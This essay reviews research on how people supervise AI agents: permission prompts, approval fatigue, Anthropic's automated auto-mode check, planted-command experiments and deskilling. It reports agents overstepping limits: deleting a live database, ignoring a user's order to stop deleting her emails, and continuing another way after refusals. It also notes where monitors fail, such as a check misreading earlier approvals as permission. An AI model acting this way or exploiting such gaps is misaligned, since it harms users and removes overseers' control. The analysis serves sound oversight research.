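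The participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement. Compared with people working alone, they avoided the manipulation more often on ten websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14, which seems to include the four ties. Only about 11 people saw each website in each condition, so a rise from 91% to 100% means one more person avoided the manipulation.

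It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the people. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five depended most on the user's judgement:

| What the website did | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected an option in advance | 33% | 80% |
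| Used confusing wording beside a checkbox | 45% | 82% |
| Pushed visitors to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised relevant information as unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Oversight seems to have helped a lot with the first two, but most people still missed the disguised information and the optional registration. Several participants treated mandatory registration as normal.

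Some of the successes were also less impressive than they look from the percentages. Participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't noticed. Stopping protects the user's data but leaves the shopping unfinished.

People also noticed less when they watched an agent. Asked whether they had noticed a manipulation, participants answered no 66% of the time when overseeing an agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and sometimes missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less effort for examining the page.

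A live session might produce different results, since the user could take over the browser. But she would have to wait while the agent worked, and most people have other things to do.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used agents at work, most of them daily. It identifies four forms of oversight in their everyday work.

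Developers did much of their supervision before the agent had done anything. Before assigning a task, they set limits on the agent, for instance by listing things it must never delete (a priori control). They then worked out a plan with it and broke large jobs into smaller ones (co-planning). Once it started, they could watch its steps and stop it (real-time monitoring). Afterwards, they examined and corrected what it had produced (post hoc review).

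Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers delegated small tasks that the agents finished quickly. Intervening did not always help either, since some developers found it easier to start again than to correct an agent that had gone off track.

How closely the developers reviewed the finished code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing the code was hard because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. When they asked the agent to fix a problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

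The developers took shortcuts in this work. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it did. One said that what happened in between didn't matter as long as the plan and the result looked right. But abandoned plans were among the most common complaints Mittal and colleagues counted. A plausible plan can also mislead people from the start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found this in an experiment where 248 people used agents for simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments.

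Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, although every silent flaw in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed the checks. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That is true, but writing such tests is about as hard as writing an instruction that leaves nothing open to interpretation.

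A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd. This quickly catches obvious mistakes, but it can miss silent flaws because they don't look odd.

Finally, developers tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". Trusting agents in unfamiliar areas is probably the riskiest of the shortcuts, since the people in the experiment who knew least about programming also caught the fewest flaws. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and was reassured when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

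Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce more than anyone can fully review. They seem right that reviewing everything is unrealistic, but they interviewed experienced people at well-resourced firms, including 12 at the researchers' own company. Less experienced users need shortcuts just as much but know less about when those shortcuts fail.

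### When it makes sense not to check

Skipping a check is not always over-reliance. Several people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they did so deliberately when little was at stake, and the researchers agree that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability p, a check catches the mistake with probability d, and catching it saves an amount L. The check is worthwhile if p × d × L is more than the time it takes is worth. If the traveller's agent gets one booking in 20 wrong and each mistake costs $94, a check before payment that always catches the mistake saves $4.70 on average, which is probably worth a minute of her time. A check that catches 39% of mistakes saves only $1.83, which may not be. A vague look over the result can therefore be a worse use of her time than either checking the date carefully or not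 checking at all.

Some of the participants who missed silent flaws may have been saving effort in this way. But someone who skips a check for good reasons should know that she doesn't know whether the work is correct. Most of those participants were confident that the work was correct, even though the agent had produced flawed code in two tasks out of three.

The reasoning also depends on p, which users learn mainly from experience. Every mistake they miss looks like a success. If the agent gets one booking in 20 wrong and the traveller notices 39% of the mistakes, it will appear to get only about one in 50 wrong. She may then check less, notice fewer mistakes and become more confident. One interviewee described examining an AI system's work at first, then leaving it to work on its own once it was doing a good job.

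L is hard to estimate too, because it depends on what the agent does, not just on what the user asked for. Crane's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted PocketOS's live database. A small error can become expensive if an agent repeats it across 300 invoices. If the agent has already sent an email, checking it afterwards may help very little, which is one reason products require approval beforehand.

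Even a user with good estimates may leave out losses that fall on other people. The traveller can reasonably decide to risk her own $94, but a developer who skips a five-minute check on billing software is mostly risking customers' refunds, and the customers might have wanted the check done.

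## Does clicking "approve" amount to consent or control?

Checking finished work comes too late for some actions, so many agents show a permission prompt before taking them. The prompt gives the user a form of control, because she can stop a mistake, and it also asks for her consent to the action. A person can have either without the other. An observer with an off-switch has some control over an agent without having agreed to any particular action. A user who knowingly approves a payment has consented to it, even if she can't stop the agent from paying the wrong amount.

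### What a prompt shows

A coding agent's approval prompt typically shows the command to be run or the file to be changed. The user can allow the action once, allow it and stop the agent from asking about similar ones, or refuse.

The text of a command often reveals little about what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a project's set-up script. The command is two words long and looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run, none of which appears in the prompt. Other prompts show long chains of commands that even a programmer needs time to decipher. In 31 of the 290 reports the researchers studied, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed choice.

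Prompts also tend to leave out whether an action can be undone and why the task needs it. Users care about both, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. About two thirds of those who answered questions about permissions were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. The paper recommends that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action.

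The traveller's prompts are easier to understand. "Pay this airline $94?" describes what her approval will do in words she would use herself, though it too leaves out the terms of the fare.

### Alternatives to asking every time

A user who doesn't want to answer a prompt for every action has several other options:

| Arrangement | What the user decides | In the flight example |
| --- | --- | --- |
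| Prompt for each action | Each action, just before it happens | She approves the payment, then each email |
| Session-wide grant | One kind of action, for the rest of the session | She approves the first email and lets the agent send the others |
| Standing rules | Kinds of action, before the task begins | She tells the agent always to ask before spending and never to delete mail |
| Full auto-approval | The task only | The agent pays and sends the emails without asking |
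| Automated check | The task, and perhaps some actions the check blocks | A second model compares the payment and emails with her request and blocks any that look risky |

Most agent products offer more than one form of user control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during a task, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. Each option trades user effort against security. Boundaries tend to widen over time because every click on "always allow" adds a permission that nothing later removes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

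Many people choose the broadest options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users have turned approval prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

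Auto-approval played a part in 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. That doesn't show how much risk auto-approval adds, since nobody knows how many uneventful sessions also used it.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. Suppose one request in 100 is bad. A perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests, and one who never read them would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% might have refused the bad request and two harmless ones, or refused three harmless ones and approved the bad one. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how often users refuse bad requests.

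Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything. But even a perfectly attentive user would probably reject plans more often than commands. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Most commands are small steps in work the user has already agreed to.

### The planted command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. They also ran the same commands past Anthropic's automated check. The published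 totals give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89%). Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, but the decline fits the older research on complacency. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because most testers approved the command even when it came early.

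This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, because every planted command deserved a refusal. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so someone who noticed the danger might have approved the command anyway, thinking the test environment was disposable. People would presumably refuse more often if the command threatened their own files. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in ordinary work.

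Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it had built the automated check and published the experiment to justify making the check the default in Claude Code. Clearly dangerous commands are probably the easiest kind for such a check to recognise. An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees authorised, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

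The software developer Simon Willison was persuaded that people can't stay safe by approving every step. But Willison (2026) noted that the check had still let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Prompts in plain language

People did better in an experiment with short sessions and plainly worded prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests, such as reading her bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

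One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The difference from 13.6% should not be attributed to the wording alone. These participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for actions they had reason to refuse, and many of those actions were presumptuous rather than dangerous.

A second group saw prompts for only ten actions, which a model had selected in advance. These included all seven excessive actions, but the group blocked only 53.9% of them. Selecting the right actions for review doesn't guarantee that people will block the excessive ones.

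A third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 excessive actions, or about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan could not determine why they approved more than the other groups. The three groups felt about equally in control.

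Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. About nine in ten people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and they may have been glad of the offer. A user can widen the scope of a task by saying yes. Approvals of actions that people had earlier said the agent should never take are harder to explain. In the group that wrote rules, participants approved 24 of 56 such actions when the agent asked. They may have changed their minds once they saw the context, or they may have approved without thinking. No real money or private data was at stake, so it is hard to know how much thought they gave the requests.

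### What developers say they do

People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

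The 61% includes developers who often approved just one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since an action can be familiar or low-risk. But 21% of developers often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for requests to access the internet and outside services.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were less careful about approvals. Among them, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more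 approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But about three quarters gave more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

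The respondents were describing their own habits, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. Still, watching for a few alarming kinds of request and letting the rest through is a reasonable way to ration attention. It works only when a dangerous request looks alarming, so it would not help with the set-up script.

### Interrupting instead of approving

As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve individual actions less often but interrupt the agent more. New users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

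Experienced users may supervise better by letting the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong. But someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may replace refusals. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

People seem to interrupt mainly to keep the work on course. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting can rescue a long task that is slowly going wrong, but it offers little protection against a single harmful action, which can finish before anyone steps in, as when PocketOS lost its database within nine seconds.

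For users to have control, an agent also has to stop when they interrupt it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Testing a click against the conditions of consent

Consent needs knowledge, freedom to refuse and specific agreement. Users often click "approve" without the necessary knowledge, either because they haven't read the prompt or because they can't tell from it what the command will do.

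A user who clicks "approve" without reading the request has still decided to trust the agent, much as someone who signs a contract unread has decided to trust the other party. But she has agreed to a general arrangement in which the agent does the ordinary things the task needs. If she had no idea that the agent could delete a live database, it is a stretch to say that she consented to the deletion, though she may have been careless not to read the request.

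Refusing a single prompt is usually easy, but refusing or even reading hundreds of them takes time that an employer may not allow. One developer told Wu and colleagues that staff were under heavy pressure to use AI even though it added more work than it saved. A user in such a workplace can refuse any particular command, but she cannot refuse the working conditions that make her click through most of them.

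A refusal also has to affect what the agent does. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Users often want the agent to find an alternative, such as a way to finish the job without a confidential file, but they may have meant to rule out the result as well as the method. The researchers suggest that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

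It is hardest to show that a user agreed to a specific action when the software relies on an earlier approval. A traveller who approves one email to a colleague and clicks "don't ask again" has not considered a later message to a client. Salerno and colleagues warn that users may keep approving actions because they are tired or facing deadlines, so software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what they want in future.

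Automated checks run into the same problem. When Anthropic examined the overreaching actions its check had missed, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the new action. For example, a request to tidy up some work does not authorise a destructive step the user never mentioned.

A click can still be consent. The traveller who reads "Pay $94 for a flight arriving Monday evening, no refund?" and presses yes has consented to that purchase. But a programmer who clicks through the sixtieth command of the afternoon has probably agreed to little more than letting the work continue.

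### Automated checks by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, its automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In auto mode, actions the check classifies as safe go ahead without an approval prompt, while those it classifies as risky are blocked and the agent looks for another approach.

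In Claude Code, the check is a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. Routine steps such as reading files skip this review. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the user starts getting approval prompts again.

The main argument for the change is that the check catches more than people do. In the experiment with planted commands, people let through 86% and the check let through 11%. An agent would have to attempt about eight times as many such commands under the check for the same number to get through. The margin would still be wide if people with something at stake were much more careful than the testers and agents attempted more actions when nobody interrupted them.

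Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results from real work support the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs.

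Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the check, because the models already resisted nearly all such attacks without it. With prompts turned off and no additional safeguards, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time.

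The main argument against the change is that nobody decides on individual actions any more. Wang and colleagues argue that the user has to stay involved because only she can say what she wants. Her instructions leave things out, and a better model cannot recover information she never gave. In April 2026, none of the products they reviewed relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They took this as a sign that developers had found human participation indispensable. Anthropic's new default weakens that inference but not the argument about missing information.

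A check designed to catch dangerous actions is unlikely to stop a harmless one that the user would not have chosen. It might allow a non-refundable $94 fare, and it would not have given the students a chance to read the email to their professor before it went out.

This matters more now that the default extends beyond coding. Anthropic notes that its published data cover only Claude Code, and mistakes outside programming are often harder to undo.

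Anthropic's earlier account also said that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, already does this. He uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the work affects other teams. People can only do this if they know in advance which work is high-stakes, and Crane didn't know that his was.

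Defenders of the default can reply that many users had already stopped deciding whether to approve each request. Removing the prompts takes very little control away from someone who approves requests without reading them, and it may free her attention for plans, which people do challenge. It also removes a misleading record, because anyone reading a log full of approvals after an accident could conclude that the user authorised each step, even if she understood almost none of them.

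Under auto mode, the user can only consent to the arrangement as a whole. That could be an improvement, since it is easier to decide carefully once how far to trust an agent than to judge several hundred commands. She would need to know roughly what the check blocks and how often it fails, and be able to choose prompts instead. Anthropic lets users switch modes and doesn't change a default that someone has pinned. But for anyone who has never set a preference, new sessions start in auto mode after a notice in the product, and people who click through permission prompts may well click through that notice too.

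## Does relying on agents weaken the people who supervise them?

In the experiment with planted flaws, skilled programmers caught more of the agent's mistakes than beginners did. But programmers usually become skilled by writing code, which is the work they now hand to agents. If people who delegate lose their skills, or never acquire them, supervision that works today may not work in ten years.

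### The irony of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants run by automatic control systems. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator the rest, which mostly meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed. But automation removes the routine work that used to prepare operators for emergencies.

Physical skills fade without use. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot in both directions. After a long spell of monitoring, formerly experienced operators may overshoot too, and then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their own corrections. Knowledge also fades, because people best remember what they use often. And since operators step in only when something has gone wrong, they need more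 skill than usual when they are out of practice.

Bainbridge also expected the harm to be delayed, because the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and their successors would not have that experience. Similarly, most experienced developers today learned to program before coding agents existed, so studies of how well they supervise agents may overestimate how well the next generation will do it.

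Some of this doesn't apply to supervising AI agents. A programmer can usually stop an agent and spend an afternoon working out what it did, so fast reactions matter less, but she still needs to understand what she is reading.

### The argument applied to agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the irony to AI agents, summing up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research and contains no new data. The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

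| Step | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Supervising an agent takes knowledge of the work and sustained attention | Well supported by research on automation and coding agents |
| Extended use of AI wears these down | Good evidence that attention flags; mixed evidence of lasting skill loss, mostly from tools that only assist |
| Supervisors therefore catch fewer of an agent's mistakes over time | Conjecture |
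| Their careless approvals train later agents to be easier to approve | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues tend to treat tiredness and loss of skill together, but the difference matters. A user who has stopped reading permission prompts by late afternoon may read them again the next morning, but rest won't help someone who misunderstands them because she has forgotten, or never learned, how databases work. They also cite evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but reduced activity during a task doesn't show that a person has lost the ability to do it alone.

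To test the argument directly, researchers would have to track over months or years how many mistakes people catch when they supervise agents. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes systematic study of how repeated delegation affects people's capacity for independent deliberation as "almost entirely absent". The best evidence so far comes from people using AI that helps with a task but doesn't act for them.

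### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

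The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect was large, at roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

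The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, typically three each instead of one, and had to fix them alone.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, were nearly as quick and averaged 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

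The experiment shows that people learned less about a library in one hour, not that anyone lost a skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls this failure to become good at something "never-skilling", and distinguishes it from deskilling, where an expert stops practising and gets worse. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect, because agents require even less participation, but they didn't test one. The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible and none of them needed the library for a job.

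### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in experts comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use software that marks possible polyps on the screen while the endoscopist moves the camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

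The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres who performed 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

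The Hospitalist reported that once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it. Doctors were therefore unlikely to be saving the software for particular patients. Random assignment doesn't rule out differences between the earlier and later patients, or a change in season. The fall was steeper in centres with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers, but an unusually high rate tends to drop back anyway.

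A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
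| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was the temporary improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the software. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss among experienced doctors, whose results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

The two studies also tested different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. I expect most people who supervise agents to be in the Polish doctors' position, because someone who has to step in when an agent fails has probably been relying on it until then.

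Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI might lower detection in unassisted examinations, "suggesting a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as HMP Global Learning Network reported. The doctors may have got used to looking less carefully without forgetting how to recognise an adenoma, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill but just as bad for the patient.

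Assistance can also build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six people, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

### Do careless approvals train worse agents?

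Mitchell and colleagues worry about how agents are trained as well as about the skill of the people supervising them. A tired user might accept a doubtful plan because it reads well, even though an alert user might reject it. If the developer counts the tired user's approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next user even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, but only if developers train on approvals without checking whether they were deserved.

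The most relevant data come from chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in about one conversation in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

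Some users sent personal messages the chatbot had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone became less able to write their own messages.

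In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. This supports the idea that people can approve of things that are bad for them. But ratings were below average when users had visibly acted against their values, often because those users had come to regret what they did.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to steer training by predicting which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the full set. So the model did little to discourage disempowering answers, but it also didn't show the consistent preference for them that a feedback loop requires.

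That test used chat responses, and its results might not hold for approvals of an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are replacing some human feedback with feedback from AI models. They see this as a reason not to count on people to correct bad training, but it would also weaken a loop that depends on tired people's approvals.

### Supervising as a skill

People who stop doing a task may become better at directing it. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, a model rated how much expertise each user showed in the task at hand. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

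A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. Verified success means there was evidence, such as passing tests, that the user's goal was met. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others.

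Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Their experience directing people may help them direct an agent, or they may just be more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

These results support the claim that supervising an agent takes knowledge, but they suggest that it need not be knowledge of the task the agent has taken over. The accountant can hand over the programming and remain an expert in accounting, but she puts that expertise at greater risk if she hands over the accounts too.

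The study has three weaknesses as evidence about supervision. The model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went well. A session with a flaw that the tests missed would have counted as a success. The analysis also didn't track whether individual users gained or lost expertise.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to supervise agents. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more, and participants in the planted-flaw experiment improved after seeing their results, although previous experience with agents made no measurable difference. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only through use and feedback on the results, which would explain why experience alone may not be enough. Supervisors who never hear about the mistakes they missed get little of this feedback, even with plenty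 of practice.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect that adapting will be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

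### When losing a skill is an ethical loss

People often give up skills without anyone being worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on those values. By that test, a traveller who forgets how to compare fares is probably not disempowered, but an engineer who can no longer tell what an agent has done in her name may be.

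The loss is more serious when other people depend on the skill. If the fall in the Polish study was due to the doctors, they missed an adenoma in roughly six of every 100 patients examined without AI that they would have found a few months earlier. Those patients had no say in how the clinic used its software and could not have noticed the change. People who take responsibility for others' health or money have a duty to stay competent that a hobbyist doesn't.

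It also matters whether the person chose to give up the skill. An experienced developer who is tired of debugging knows what she is giving up, but a trainee has never had the skill and can't easily judge its value. If her employer wants everything done quickly, it gets faster work, but she will lack the skill when she looks for her next job. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. Some people also use AI without pressure from an employer. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

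Some people value a skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She thought monitoring without the skill to take over was one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible".

The hardest cases are those where nobody is left who could take over. How much this matters depends on whether the work can stop. Bainbridge contrasted processes that are cheap to shut down with an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to keep under control. If everyone forgot how to book flights, they could relearn it in an afternoon, but a hospital can't close while its staff learn to understand the software that agents wrote for it. A workplace can lose a skill without anyone acting badly, because each employee can reasonably stop practising it as long as enough colleagues continue.

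Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, among other remedies, to maintain skills, but this may put other people at risk. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps more often with the software, so a doctor who examines a patient without it to stay in practice may be more likely to miss a polyp. Programmers can avoid this risk by practising on code that nobody depends on.

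## Are people readier to do wrong through an agent?

Supervision works only if the user wants to catch what her agent does wrong, and sometimes she would rather not know. Suppose the traveller tells her agent, "Get my $94 back." The fare allows no refund, but the airline makes exceptions for illness, so the agent writes that she was in hospital. She might never have typed that lie herself, but with an agent she only had to ask for her money.

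### The moral cost of cheating

People often pass up a chance to profit by lying, partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, call this the moral cost of cheating and argue that delegating to a machine can lower it in two ways. A person can give a vague instruction, profit from the resulting lie, and still claim, perhaps even to herself, that she never asked for it (plausible deniability). And a human delegate asked to act dishonestly faces a moral cost too and may refuse, whereas a machine faces none.

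They tested this in 13 experiments, grouped into four studies.

### Reporting a die roll

In the first two studies, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

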